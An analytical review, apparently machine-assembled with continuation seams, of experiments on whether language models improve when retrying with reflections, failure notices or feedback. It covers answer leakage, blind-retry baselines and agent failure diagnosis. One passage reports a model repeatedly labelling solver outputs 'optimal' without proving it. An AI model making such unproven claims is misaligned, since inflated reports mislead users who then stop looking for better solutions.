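| Keywords | 46 | 21% |
| Advice | 54 | 25% |
| Instructions | 63 | 29% |
| Explanation | 90 | 42% |
| Solution | 139 | 65% |
| Composite | 146 | 68% |
| Unredacted | 185 | 86% |

Almost a third of the errors, 67 of the 214, came from the analytical reasoning part of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Renze and Guven warn that this exam could have skewed the totals, because it also showed the largest gains. Its gains were largest mainly because it had the most wrong answers to fix. Leaving it out doesn't change the order: retry corrects 20% of the remaining errors, advice 29%, explanation 48% and solution 65%.

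### Retrying and guessing

GPT-4 was right 19% of the time in the retry arm. A random guess that excluded its first, wrong answer would be right 25% of the time on a five-option question and 33% on a four-option one. Renze and Guven's prompt for the second attempt didn't include the first answer, so GPT-4 could exclude it only by arriving at it again. But even a random guess among all the options would be right 20–25% of the time.

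The failure notice may still have helped with careless mistakes. On the mathematics part of the SAT, a college entrance exam, GPT-4 corrected 9 of its 10 errors after the notice alone, more than guessing can explain. On the other nine exams, it corrected 32 of 204, or 16%. Many of those questions were probably too hard for it, and a model with a firm but mistaken belief can do worse than one that guesses.

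*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models often repeated the same one or two options however many times they were told these were wrong. Llama 4 Maverick correctly answered about 86% of a set of four-option science questions within ten attempts, when told only that its previous answer was wrong. Guessing without repeating an answer would have reached 100% by the fourth attempt.

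Even at temperature zero, any change to the prompt can change a model's answer. Adding any sentence, whether or not it mentioned a failure, might therefore have produced some of the 41 recoveries.

### How the correct answer leaks

The models wrote their reflections with the correct answer in front of them. Redaction removed the answer's letter and wording but could leave the reasoning that led to it. The example in Renze and Guven's reflection prompt asks for the number of letters in the name of Iowa State University's city, multiplied by the number in the name of its state. In the example solution, "Ames" and "Iowa" have four letters each, so the answer is 4 × 4 = 16. Redaction would remove the 16 and leave the 4 × 4, so a model reading the solution would only have to multiply.

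Renze and Guven acknowledge in a footnote that explanations, instructions and solutions indirectly leak information about the answer. They add that the models produced this information themselves, given only the correct answer. A model in real use, however, usually doesn't have the correct answer.

The medical exam results suggest that leakage mattered. GPT-4 missed 23 questions on the exam, which largely tests factual knowledge. When it retried them, it answered 2 correctly with a notice, 15 with an explanation and 17 with a solution. Reflecting on a mistake usually can't supply a medical fact that the model lacks. But a model that is given the correct option can often explain why it is right, and the explanation will then point to that option.

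Renze and Guven argue that redaction removed direct leakage, because unredacted reflections did much better than redacted ones. *ConvCodeWorld* (2025), a benchmark for feedback on code, uses similar reasoning. Models scored higher when they saw the correct program than when they saw feedback based on it, so the feedback was probably not a copy of the program. These comparisons show that not every reflection or piece of feedback gave away the answer, but many still could have.

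Suppose a share s of GPT-4's solutions were as useful as unredacted reflections, and the rest were no more useful than a failure notice. GPT-4 would then recover 41 + s(185 − 41) questions. It actually recovered 139, so s = 98/144, or 68%. The same calculation gives 34% for explanations and 9% for advice. These percentages show how much leakage is compatible with the results. They are not estimates of leakage, since a reflection can help in other ways.

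### Measuring leakage

The number of leaks researchers count depends on how they define a leak. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) counts a hint as a leak only if it contains the answer or an equivalent expression. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, also counts key intermediate results that the student should have worked out. A hint that "Ames" and "Iowa" each have four letters would be a leak only under the broader definition. Jiang and colleagues masked the final answer and usually kept the intermediate steps, but in multiplication problems they also masked the partial products, because otherwise the model would only have had to add them up.

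A more informative test varies whether the feedback writer has the answer. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had one model attempt a problem up to ten times, with a teacher model giving feedback after each failure. With four Gemma 4 models in both roles, giving the teacher the answer raised final accuracy on language puzzles from 19.5% to 46.3%, but on visual puzzles only from 36.2% to 40.8%. In olympiad mathematics, accuracy averaged over the ten attempts rose from 42.8% to 47.5%, and giving the teacher the full solution did no better. How much an answer key helps therefore depends heavily on the task, and leakage may not explain all of Renze and Guven's gains.

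In the same study, a language-model judge found leaks in no more than 5% of the teachers' messages. That could still matter, because a problem that takes ten attempts involves nine messages. If each message had an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, 37% of these conversations would contain at least one leak. Access to the answer may also have helped teachers find the student's mistake without revealing the answer.

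Cupiał and colleagues also tested what models gain from their own feedback when they don't have the answer. Compared with an instruction to revise the previous solution, writing feedback first increased the average improvement by 1.5 to 6.0 points across four tasks. In olympiad mathematics, six of the thirteen models finished with a higher score when they wrote feedback, six with a lower one, and one with the same score. This is a much less impressive result for self-reflection than Renze and Guven's.

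Good feedback from another model helped even without the answer. With the best of thirteen teachers, scores improved by 16 points more than with unguided revision in mathematics, and by 10 points more in the language puzzles. Choosing the best teacher after seeing the results exaggerates these gains, but they are large enough that a real benefit seems likely.

Researchers who have already used an answer key can at least repeat their analysis without the texts that leaked answers. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) did this for feedback to human learners. Two of the differences it found between kinds of feedback were significant only when the leaking texts were included. Excluding these texts is an imperfect remedy, because leaks may be more common on some kinds of question than others.

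Withholding the correct answer from the start is safer. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), which turns agents' failures into training examples, gives the reflecting model the task, the reason for the failure and a record of the attempt, but not the correct answer or the hidden tests.

### Separating the components

Even without leakage, Renze and Guven's arms would not fully separate the components of a reflection, because a single prompt produced all five texts, with the explanation first and the advice last. The model had already solved the problem again, using the correct answer, before it wrote its instructions and advice. The "general" advice in their example includes a reminder that a product comes from multiplying numbers, not adding them, which is almost a diagnosis of a specific error. A model asked only for advice might write something less useful.

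Using a single prompt also meant that the composite arm contained the same text as the individual arms, so differences between them don't come from chance variation in the writing.

The texts also differed in length, from a few keywords to the whole collection, and there was no placebo. Renze and Guven plausibly conclude that reflections with more information work better, but some of the gain could have come from the extra text itself. Redaction may have reduced the gain, since the program often removed harmless words along with the answers.

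Renze and Guven report p < 0.001 for every kind of reflection on every model. But these tests use the single attempt as the baseline, and no arm could score below it. The published statistics match the version of McNemar's test with a continuity correction, a small adjustment for working with whole numbers. With b recoveries and no losses, the statistic is

(b − 1)²/b.

The test statistic for the 41 recoveries in the retry arm is 40²/41 ≈ 39.02. A p-value below 0.001 requires a statistic above 10.83, and 13 recoveries are enough, since 12²/13 ≈ 11.08. Thirteen recoveries are 6% of GPT-4's wrong answers, far fewer than it would have recovered by guessing.

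Comparing each kind of reflection with the retry arm is more useful. The published totals don't show which questions each arm recovered, but they still support some conclusions:

- Explanations, solutions and the composite beat retry by a significant margin, however much their recoveries overlapped.
- Keywords recovered only five more questions than retry. Even if they recovered all the questions that retry did, the p-value would be 0.06.
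- Advice recovered 13 more questions than retry. If it recovered everything that retry did, p is about 0.0002. If the two overlapped only as much as chance would predict, p is about 0.17.

### Differences between models

The order of the arms for GPT-4 doesn't hold for every model. This table gives the recovery rates for all nine models, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Wrong answers | Retry | Keywords | Advice | Instructions | Explanation | Solution | Composite | Unredacted |
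|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 208 | 27% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 56% | 71% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 214 | 19% | 21% | 25% | 29% | 42% | 65% | 68% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 249 | 25% | 22% | 29% | 21% | 24% | 27% | 26% | 89% |
| Mistral Large | 277 | 17% | 26% | 29% | 29% | 37% | 60% | 62% | 72% |
| Command R+ | 359 | 29% | 36% | 26% | 44% | 36% | 56% | 65% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 383 | 28% | 31% | 28% | 28% | 34% | 38% | 41% | 69% |
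| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 404 | 22% | 24% | 27% | 27% | 51% | 58% | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 2 70B | 624 | 17% | 30% | 34% | 32% | 45% | 36% | 47% | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B | 703 | 11% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 28% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gained almost nothing from reflection, with an overall accuracy of 81.3% with a failure notice and 81.5% with the composite. Accuracy rose to 97.2% with the answers left in, so the model could use a reflection that contained the answer. Its reflections may have contained little else of use, or redaction may have removed too much.

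Command R+ scored 73.3% with advice and 74.5% with a failure notice alone. It also did better with instructions than with explanations, whereas most models did the reverse. Both Llama models did better with an explanation than with a full solution. Llama 2 7B corrected only 28% of its errors even with the correct answer in its prompt, so its low scores in the other arms are weak evidence of the quality of the reflections.

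The most consistent result is that explanations beat both a bare notice and advice in eight of the nine models. The small differences are less reliable because server errors, mostly caused by content filters, could have affected up to 2.8% of the questions (28) for Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mistral Large. The gap between keywords and retry for Mistral Large is about the same size.

### Reflection on an open-ended task

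Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, used a similar design on a task with no single correct answer to leak. They had eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question must have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

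Each model produced four questions in each of eight sessions. It invented the questions in half of the sessions and looked for existing trick questions that were not from the test in the other half. Three language models graded every question, and a question was rejected if any of them gave it a fail. The model then wrote three texts about its failures (keywords, an explanation and instructions) and used each one separately to try to replace the rejected questions. In a fourth arm, it tried again without any of these texts.

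The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. As in Renze and Guven's study, the models retried only their failures. If the second attempts had succeeded as often as the first, the pass rate would have reached 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 41%, without any benefit from reflection.

| Task | First pass rate | Final pass rate | Expected if second attempts were as good as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
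| Inventing questions | 17.2% | 28.1% | 31% |
| Finding questions | 28.9% | 60.2% | 49% |

The final rates average all four arms, including the simple retry. The last column is probably a little too high because failures were more common in sessions where the task was harder for the model. It still suggests that most of the overall improvement came from another attempt, with some extra benefit when the models were looking for existing questions.

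In 85% of failed second attempts (484 of 567), the failure was in the same category as the first. Much of this overlap could be due to chance, because a few categories accounted for most failures. When Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the categories at random, 75% still matched. The repeat rate was only slightly lower after the three written reflections (84–85%) than after a simple retry (89%), and the differences were not significant.

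A model can discuss a rule and still break it. In one attempt, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake and wrote that the riddle was not part of the test, although it was. On the second attempt, the model chose the same riddle and gave the same justification.

Explanations produced the largest average improvement and beat the other three arms after correction for multiple comparisons. When each model was analyzed separately, the advantage was not significant in six of the eight. Simple retries did about as well as keywords and instructions. There is some uncertainty in these results because the graders agreed only moderately with human judges.

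Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that reflection helped more in Renze and Guven's study because multiple-choice questions limit the possible answers. Leakage may also explain part of the difference, since the models in Weatherhead and colleagues' study had no correct answer to use. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and Weatherhead and colleagues did not test a written solution, the single kind of text that helped GPT-4 most.

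## Measuring what the cause explanation adds

Explanations beat a bare failure notice for eight of Renze and Guven's nine models, but the models had the correct answer when they wrote the explanations. A fairer experiment gives the retry only information that a working system could obtain, and compares it with a retry that gets a failure notice or a placebo. The information could come from sources such as a failed test, which may show the input and the expected and actual outputs but leaves the model to work out the cause, or a reviewer who states the cause directly. Feedback that states a cause usually hints at the remedy too, so few experiments isolate the explanation completely.

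### Better feedback on the same failed program

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues tested the quality of explanations by changing who wrote them. GPT-4 tried to repair its own failed programs for problems from APPS, a collection of coding exercises and competition problems. It used either its own feedback or feedback from 16 human programmers. The failed programs and the repairing model stayed the same. With GPT-4's feedback, 33.3% of repairs passed all the tests, compared with 52.6% with human feedback.

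They also gave GPT-3.5 feedback written by GPT-4. This improved its repairs enough that repairing programs worked slightly better than using the same budget to generate new ones.

Poor explanations were part of the problem. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of 80 pieces of GPT-4's feedback to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 from the human programmers. But a programmer who understands a bug usually knows how to fix it, and the feedback could include the fix. The experiment therefore shows that better feedback leads to better repairs, but not how much of the improvement came from knowing the cause.

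### Evidence from failed tests

Test results are the easiest information to get about an error, since running the program produces them. Verma found they added little for small coding models, but in June 2026 İşcan found a clear benefit on a much harder set of problems.

İşcan tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each unit was one problem paired with one model, and the test included only the 290 units for which eight earlier attempts had all failed the public tests. Every arm made four new attempts at each unit. A unit counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the public tests and a hidden set that never appeared in a prompt. The table gives the results for the main arms, two of which were calculated from the published differences.

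| What the model saw | Units solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Original prompt only (blind retry) | 26 |
| Failed program | 8 |
| Failed program and placebo bullet points | 11 |
| Failed program and facts from the failed tests | 26 |

The model solved 15 more units when its prompt paired the failed program with real facts than when it paired the same program with placebo bullet points. So the content of the feedback helped, but only enough to offset the harm from showing the model its failed program.

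İşcan also tested the failure instruction without the program and found no clear effect (a difference of 3 units, p = 0.36). Most of the 18-unit loss therefore seems to come from having the failed program in the prompt. İşcan does not attribute the loss to the code itself, because including it also made the prompt longer.

The 26–26 tie doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two arms mostly solved different units, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 14 units in each direction, more than half of what either arm solved. The advantage over the placebo is also less secure than its low p-value suggests, because it reversed in a small separate sample of units. In İşcan's later experiments, two other kinds of content, a program that had nearly passed and a record of the program's execution, only tied with a placebo.

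İşcan's follow-up in July tested 40 hard units, again with four attempts per arm. This time, the feedback came from a component that had learned patterns from earlier errors. Counting only the public tests, the model solved 10 units with real error content and 12 with the placebo. İşcan also trained small additions to a model's weights. That model solved 8 units with an addition trained on real error content, the same number as without an addition, and 10 with one trained on mismatched error content.

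These results provide no evidence that the error content helps, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. If two arms disagreed on 10 of the 40 units, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about nine units. The July study also doesn't overturn the June one. In June, the model saw facts about the current program's failure, which are more direct evidence than a learned error pattern.

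Verma's null result and the June result may differ because the two studies selected their problems differently. Verma retried every problem that a model had failed once, including many that the model was capable of solving. At 1.5 billion parameters, blind retries fixed 42% of Verma's problems, compared with 9% of İşcan's units.

The measured effects are closer than they first appear. In İşcan's study, retrying with test facts and the failed program solved 18 more units than retrying with the failed program alone, or 6.2% of the units retried. The same calculation for Verma's study gives a gain of zero at 1.5B parameters, 6.6% at 3B and 2.7% at 7B. İşcan's gain was easier to detect because few retries succeeded in either arm. Verma's retries succeeded far more often, which leaves more room for chance differences between the arms. Verma also allowed up to eight retries and mostly used larger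 models, so the choice of problems may not fully explain the difference between the studies' results.

İşcan's selection of units should, if anything, have favoured feedback. A unit entered the test only after ordinary sampling had failed eight times, which removed most of the units where blind retries do well. Yet feedback only matched blind retries. Neither study found that giving the model a failed program with its test results worked better than a fresh start.

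### How specific the feedback is

In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (September 2026), plain-language corrections produced larger gains. The models had to translate English requirements into signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. Another step turned each formula back into English, and a panel of language models compared that English version with the original requirement. If the two didn't match, a simulated user wrote a correction.

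One requirement was that a blind stay closed for the next five minutes. The model's formula required only that the blind be closed at some point in that time. The correction explained that the blind had to stay closed the whole time, not just at one moment, and the model's next formula was right.

The table compares these detailed corrections with the generic message that the formula was wrong. The last column shows how many errors the detailed corrections removed, out of those that remained after the generic message.

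| Model | Generic message | Detailed corrections | Gain (points) | Remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.5% | 44.0% | 26.5 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 76.0% | 26.0 | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.0% | 98.0% | 10.0 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 99.5% | 9.6 | 95% |

The weaker models gained more points because they had more errors to fix, but the stronger ones made better use of the corrections. The weakest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, barely benefited. In the main experiment, its accuracy rose from 6.8% to 7.8%, even with an average of more than eight corrections per requirement. For a fan that had to run for the next 240 seconds, it wrote a formula that kept the fan running forever. It repeated the formula through ten rounds, despite corrections about the time limit.

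The corrections explained the error, but they also restated what the user wanted and sometimes added information that the model could not have worked out. Of the 500 requirements in the main experiment, 43 (8.6%) left out something essential, such as a threshold, which the simulated user could supply from a version that an expert had completed. If the subset used to test the corrections had a similar share of incomplete requirements, those requirements could account for most of the 10-point gains of the two strongest models, but not for the 26-point gains of the smaller ones. The test also compared the corrections with a failure notice rather than a blind retry, so it doesn't show whether they would have worked better than a fresh start.

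Cheng and colleagues did make that comparison in October 2026, using 12 current models. Their benchmark, DecompGym, has 81 optimization problems. For each one, a model must write a solver using a prescribed method that splits the problem into a master problem and smaller subproblems. The solver has to use that method to find a valid solution within 60 seconds, and the quantity being optimized, such as total cost, must be within 1% of its best possible value. GPT-6 Astra read each solver's code to judge whether it followed the method.

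Of the 972 first attempts, 119 failed, and both kinds of retry started from these same failures. In a blind retry, the model was given only the original task. In a reflection retry, it first read its failed code, the program's output and the judge's reasons, then wrote down what had gone wrong and what to change. It was given this explanation and the old code for the new attempt.

One reflection retry solved 94 of the failed problems and one blind retry solved 67. If the failures were independent of one another, this difference would be significant even with the least favourable overlap between the two sets of successes (p ≈ 0.003). With up to ten attempts in total, the lead shrank from 27 problems to 7 (117 against 110).

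The success rates of 66% and 39% that Cheng and colleagues report cover all retries up to the tenth attempt, so a problem that fails nine blind retries counts as nine failures in the blind rate. Counting only the first retry avoids this and gives 79% for reflection and 56% for blind retries.

The lead came mostly from one model.

| Model | Failed first attempts | Solved by one blind retry | Solved by one reflection retry |
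|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35 | 9 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 | 18 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Four other models | 11 | 10 | 11 |

The remaining two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, had no failures to retry.

Claude Sonnet 5's usual mistake was to label a solution "optimal" without proving that no better one existed. One problem was to cut a set of ordered pieces from as few lengths of stock as possible. The model's first solver found the best possible answer, 87 lengths, but proved only that this was the best answer using the cutting patterns it had generated so far. The judge explained this when it rejected the solver. After reflection, the model produced the same answer with a check that justified the label. Without reflection, it made the same mistake in all ten attempts.

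The original task already included a warning about this mistake, so the judge's reasons reminded the models of an instruction they had not followed and added no new requirement. Retrying from the same prompt was a poor way to fix an error the models made so consistently.

When Cheng and colleagues counted these unproven claims as passes, reflection's lead after one retry fell from 27 problems to 8. Of the 97 remaining failures, reflection solved 76 and blind retries solved 68, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting the claims as failures is a reasonable rule, since someone told that a solution is optimal may stop looking for a better one. But much of the measured benefit of reflection depended on this rule and on one model that repeatedly broke it.

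Reflection worked best when the feedback identified the defect. After the judge rejected a solver's method and explained why, the next reflection retry met all the criteria in 41 of 44 cases. Blind retries met them all after 38 of 101 such rejections, although many of the 101 were repeated failures on the same problems. When a valid solution missed the target for the objective, the feedback included the fact of the miss but not its size, and reflection succeeded in 25 of 64 cases.

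These two kinds of failure also differ in how hard they are to fix. Correcting a label may take a few lines of code, while finding a better solution may take a different algorithm. A cleaner test would vary the feedback on the same failure, either hiding the judge's reasons in some cases or revealing how far the solution was from the target. GPT-6 Luna's results do fit the idea that specific feedback matters. Most of its failures were missed objectives, and after three attempts it had solved 75 of the 81 problems with reflection and 76 without.

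Seeing the old code may also have affected the reflection retries. It could have made them worse, as it seems to have done with small coding models. But a strong model may do better by editing a nearly correct solver than by starting again. Adding an arm with the old code and a bare failure notice would separate the effect of seeing the code from the effect of the reflection.

The design doesn't separate explanation from advice either. The reflection prompt asked for both, and in the stock-cutting example the model listed specific changes to the code. The diagnosis also relied on reasons from GPT-6 Astra, which was stronger than most of the models it judged. The results are therefore better evidence that models can act on a good code review than that they can find their own mistakes. Cheng and colleagues ran each model only once on each problem with each kind of retry, so the smaller differences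 between models may not be reliable.

Reflection also increased token use for nine of the eleven models with comparable records, and the other two never retried. Claude Sonnet 5 went from about 105,000 to 133,000 tokens per problem, but its working time fell from 121 to 108 seconds because it needed fewer attempts.

### Diagnosing failed agent runs

An agent's decisive mistake may come long before any visible failure. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 78 failed banking tasks in which an agent missed a required step or did it incorrectly. Typically, the first such mistake came four required steps before the end. One agent had to deposit a $25 check before closing an account. It left out the amount, so the deposit failed and the agent couldn't close the account. When the agent reflected, it attributed the failure to the account information and repeated the faulty call.

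Zhao and colleagues compared several kinds of retry on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a bank. Their agent, based on Qwen3.7-max, failed 123 of 261 tasks and was allowed up to three retries on each failed task.

| Kind of retry | All 123 failures | 83 banking failures | 40 other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 53 (43.1%) | 22 | 31 |
| Evaluator's assessment of the outcome | 48 (39.0%) | 17 | 31 |
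| Reflexion | 55 (44.7%) | 22 | 33 |
| Diagnosis based on evidence from the run | 74 (60.2%) | 39 | 35 |
| Diagnosis and corrections during the retry | 85 (69.1%) | 49 | 36 |

The agent's own reflections repaired only two more tasks than blind retries did. Better-grounded diagnoses repaired 21 more, 17 of them in banking. To produce these diagnoses, the system first linked steps that depended on one another, and two detectors picked out unusual parts of the run. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then used those parts and evidence about the failed outcome to write a diagnosis and guidance for the next attempt. With GPT-5.4 on banking tasks, the method repaired 52 of 86 failures, while blind retries repaired 15.

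The comparison with Reflexion changes several things at once, including which model writes the explanation. The diagnosis arm also had a memory of which problems earlier retries had fixed. When Zhao and colleagues removed this memory from the full system, the repair rate fell 17.1 percentage points, from 69.1% to 52.0%. That drop is as large as the diagnosis arm's whole advantage over blind retries. But memory can't explain the whole advantage, because the full system fixed 36 of the 83 banking failures on the first retry, before there were any earlier repairs to remember. Blind retries fixed 22 in three tries. The full system also corrected the agent during the run, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnosis.

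It is unclear how much the detectors helped to locate the original mistake. Removing one of them cut the full system's repair rate to 46.3%, which suggests that they mattered. They picked out parts of the run that included the first violated step in 56 of 78 banking failures. But the most suspicious step was typically 5.5 steps away from the first violation, hardly better than the 6.0 for a simple rule that favoured recent steps. DeepSeek may have done much of the remaining work of locating the mistake. Giving it the full record of the run without the detectors' findings would show how much the detectors contributed.

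An explanation given at the start of a retry can also lose its influence as the run goes on. Zhao and colleagues checked whether agents broke any of the instructions in their guidance. By the fifth tool call, 71% of retries had broken none, but by the thirteenth, only about half had broken none. Adding corrections during the retry repaired 13 banking tasks that the diagnosis alone had not, but failed on 3 that the diagnosis alone had repaired (p = 0.021). The system intervened much more often in those 3 tasks, and the repeated warnings may have discouraged the agent from taking a necessary action.

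### Choosing a repair from a diagnosis

If a diagnosis helps because it identifies the cause, a wrong diagnosis should help less. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A diagnosis model assigned each failed run to one of four error types and identified the earliest faulty step. The error type determined which of several prepared repair procedures to use.

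| Type of error | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the wrong form | 41.3% | 11.1% |
| Faulty reasoning from sufficient evidence | 26.5% | 15.8% |
| Good search that missed the evidence | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Misdirected search | 16.5% | 7.2% |
| All | 22.1% | 10.5% |

Plain reruns fixed between 6.9% and 16.6% of failures, depending on the agent and model, so repairs based on a wrong diagnosis did about as well as reruns. This does not prove that accurate diagnoses caused more repairs to succeed, because failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to repair, even within one type of error. Also, "correct" only meant that a diagnosis matched the label from Qwen3.5-Plus, the larger model whose labels were used to train the diagnosis model. The first row is a special case because its repairs only had to reword an answer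 that was already right.

Jiao and colleagues provide stronger evidence by removing parts of the diagnosis. On MuSiQue, the hardest of their three question sets, the full method raised accuracy by 11.4 points. Using one generic repair for every type of error reduced the gain to 6.3 points. Keeping the error types but restarting from the beginning, instead of from the diagnosed step, reduced it to 8.6 points. So knowing both the type and the location of the error seems to have helped. An experimenter could test directly whether the diagnosis needs to be correct by repairing each failure twice, once with the best available diagnosis and once with a deliberately wrong one.

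Choosing a repair requires more than knowing that a run has failed. In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a telecoms support agent that failed 83 of 114 tasks. The five possible repairs, all prepared in advance, included replacing a support manual, adding a verification instruction to the prompt, and stopping the agent from calling several tools at once. Their system, also called DAAF, estimates whether a run has failed and predicts which repair would help. It learned to make these predictions from 5,280 trial runs with different combinations of repairs.

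| Method | Failures repaired | Successes spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with no change | 12% | 27% |
| Language model reads the run and chooses a change | 36% | 19% |
| The same, with a trained failure detector | 34% | 25% |
| DAAF without its learned effects of changes | 4% | 25% |
| DAAF | 63% | 3% |

The 27% in the first row follows from the overall success rate. It suggests that many of the successes that became failures in the next three rows reflect ordinary variation between runs rather than harm from the changes.

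Adding a failure detector didn't help the language model choose better repairs. The version of DAAF that could detect failures but had not learned what each change did had a lower repair rate than simply rerunning the agent. The language model read the whole run, but its first choice of repair was suitable in 41% of failures, barely better than the 37% expected from choosing at random. DAAF's first choice was suitable in 81% of failures.

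These repairs were changes to the agent's setup, so the study doesn't test written explanations directly. But a model that reflects on its failure also has to work out from what went wrong which change will help. Some changes may help without a diagnosis of the particular case. When Yuan and colleagues made the same extra change to the prompt's instructions on every task, after DAAF's chosen repair, the share of failures repaired rose from 63% to 82%.

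## Measuring what the advice adds

An accurate explanation of why an answer failed may not be enough for a model to work out what to do next. DecompGym, like most tests of feedback, gave the model both an explanation and advice for the retry, so its results can't show which one helped.

### Advice and explanation can fail separately

In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm in which the obvious approach fails for a hidden reason. In one, a thin card lies flat on a board and the gripper can't pick it up from above. The solution is to slide the card to the edge and grip the part that sticks out. The model controlling the arm might write a reflection that correctly identifies the card as too thin to pinch but recommends lowering the gripper more slowly, which wouldn't help.

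In another task, a key opens a lock only when turned counterclockwise. After a failed clockwise turn, a model might output an explanation that dirt is jamming the lock, along with advice to try the other direction. Following that advice would open the lock even though the explanation is false.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved about half of these tasks on the first attempt. Most of their errors disappeared when Xie and colleagues revealed the hidden cause, so the two models could usually work out the remedy themselves, and separate advice would have added little. Weaker models also had trouble carrying out the movements, so knowing the cause was not enough. The results of testing advice on one model may therefore not apply to another.

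### Four tests

Each test starts from stored failures and stored reflections, with the diagnosis and the advice in separate passages.

- **Withhold the advice.** After the model has written its reflection, a random draw determines whether the retry sees the advice. The model does the same writing in both arms, so any difference comes from reading the advice.
- **Swap the advice.** The retry sees advice of the same length from another task. If it does just as well, the advice is either useless or general enough to help with both tasks. A blind retry and a placebo can distinguish these.
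- **Change the model.** A different model retries the same task with the same advice. This shows whether the advice is useful to any model or only to some.
- **Check whether the retry follows the advice.** The experimenter turns each piece of advice into an action to look for, such as sliding the card, and counts how often retries take it with and without the advice.

The count without advice matters because a model may take the recommended action anyway. Let c be the share of retries that take it after seeing the advice, and c₀ the share that take it without the advice. Let s₁ be the success rate of retries that take the action and s₀ the rate of those that don't. If the advice has no other effect, it raises the success rate by

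(c − c₀)(s₁ − s₀).

With c = 0.8, c₀ = 0.5, s₁ = 0.6 and s₀ = 0.4, the gain is 0.06. Taking the recommended action raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the advice adds only 6 because half of the retries would have taken the action anyway. Dividing the measured gain by c − c₀ recovers the 20 points. Comparing retries that followed the advice with retries that ignored it is less reliable, since advice may be easier to follow on problems the model could have solved without it.

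### Withholding stored reflections

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test on whole reflections. A GPT-4o-mini agent attempted 100 HotPotQA questions up to five times each and 134 AlfWorld tasks up to six times each, stopping at the first success. The five conditions shared the same first attempts. In one, the agent saw its stored reflections before every retry. In three others, it kept writing reflections after failures but had a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of seeing them before each retry. In the fifth, it retried without any reflections.

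The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by each attempt in the two extreme conditions.

| Tasks and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, always shown | 36 | 43 | 46 | 48 | 49 | |
| HotPotQA, no reflections | 36 | 42 | 44 | 47 | 50 | |
| AlfWorld, always shown | 56.7 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| AlfWorld, no reflections | 56.7 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 74.6 |

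On HotPotQA, retrying without reflection raised the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 36% to 50%. In the original Reflexion experiments, by contrast, retrying without reflection never recovered a failed HotPotQA question. Reflection was ahead by one or two questions on the second to fourth attempts and behind by one on the fifth. The 95% interval for the final difference runs from −5 to +3 points, so there is no good evidence that reflection helped or hurt.

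The early lead was larger in AlfWorld, at 12 tasks after three attempts, but it shrank to two by the end. With reflections always shown, the agent tried each of its 32 unsolved tasks three more times and failed every time. The agent without reflections solved 13 of those tasks, so they weren't all impossible. One plausible reason for the failures is that the agent with reflections kept acting on the same mistaken account of what had gone wrong.

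Showing the reflections 75% of the time gave the best final AlfWorld score, 81.3%, but this was not significantly higher than always or never showing them. Averaged over all six attempts, it beat never showing them by 7.1 points (interval 0.9 to 13.3). On HotPotQA, the same schedule had the lowest final score of the five schedules, 45%, so these results don't support using it as a general setting.

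Bai and colleagues also point out that different schedules solved different tasks. The best schedule recovered 33 of the 58 AlfWorld tasks that the first attempt had failed, while the five schedules together recovered 49. But five sets of retries have more chances to succeed than one. Running one schedule five times would show how much of the difference comes from varying the schedule.

Reflections did reduce exact repeats of a failed sequence of actions, from 37.6% to 10.9% of retries in AlfWorld and from 20.0% to 4.9% in HotPotQA. No exact repeat succeeded, while changed sequences succeeded 19.5% of the time in AlfWorld and 6.0% in HotPotQA. If we treat "do something different" as the advice, the formula above gives a gain of about 5 points per retry in AlfWorld and 1 point in HotPotQA. Reflection's actual advantages on the second attempt were about 10 and 2 points, so avoiding repeats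 could account for roughly half of its early benefit. A higher sampling temperature might provide some of that benefit without any advice.

Their main study used newer models and two other sets of tasks. MiniWoB consists of small exercises in using web pages, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. Each agent had up to six attempts.
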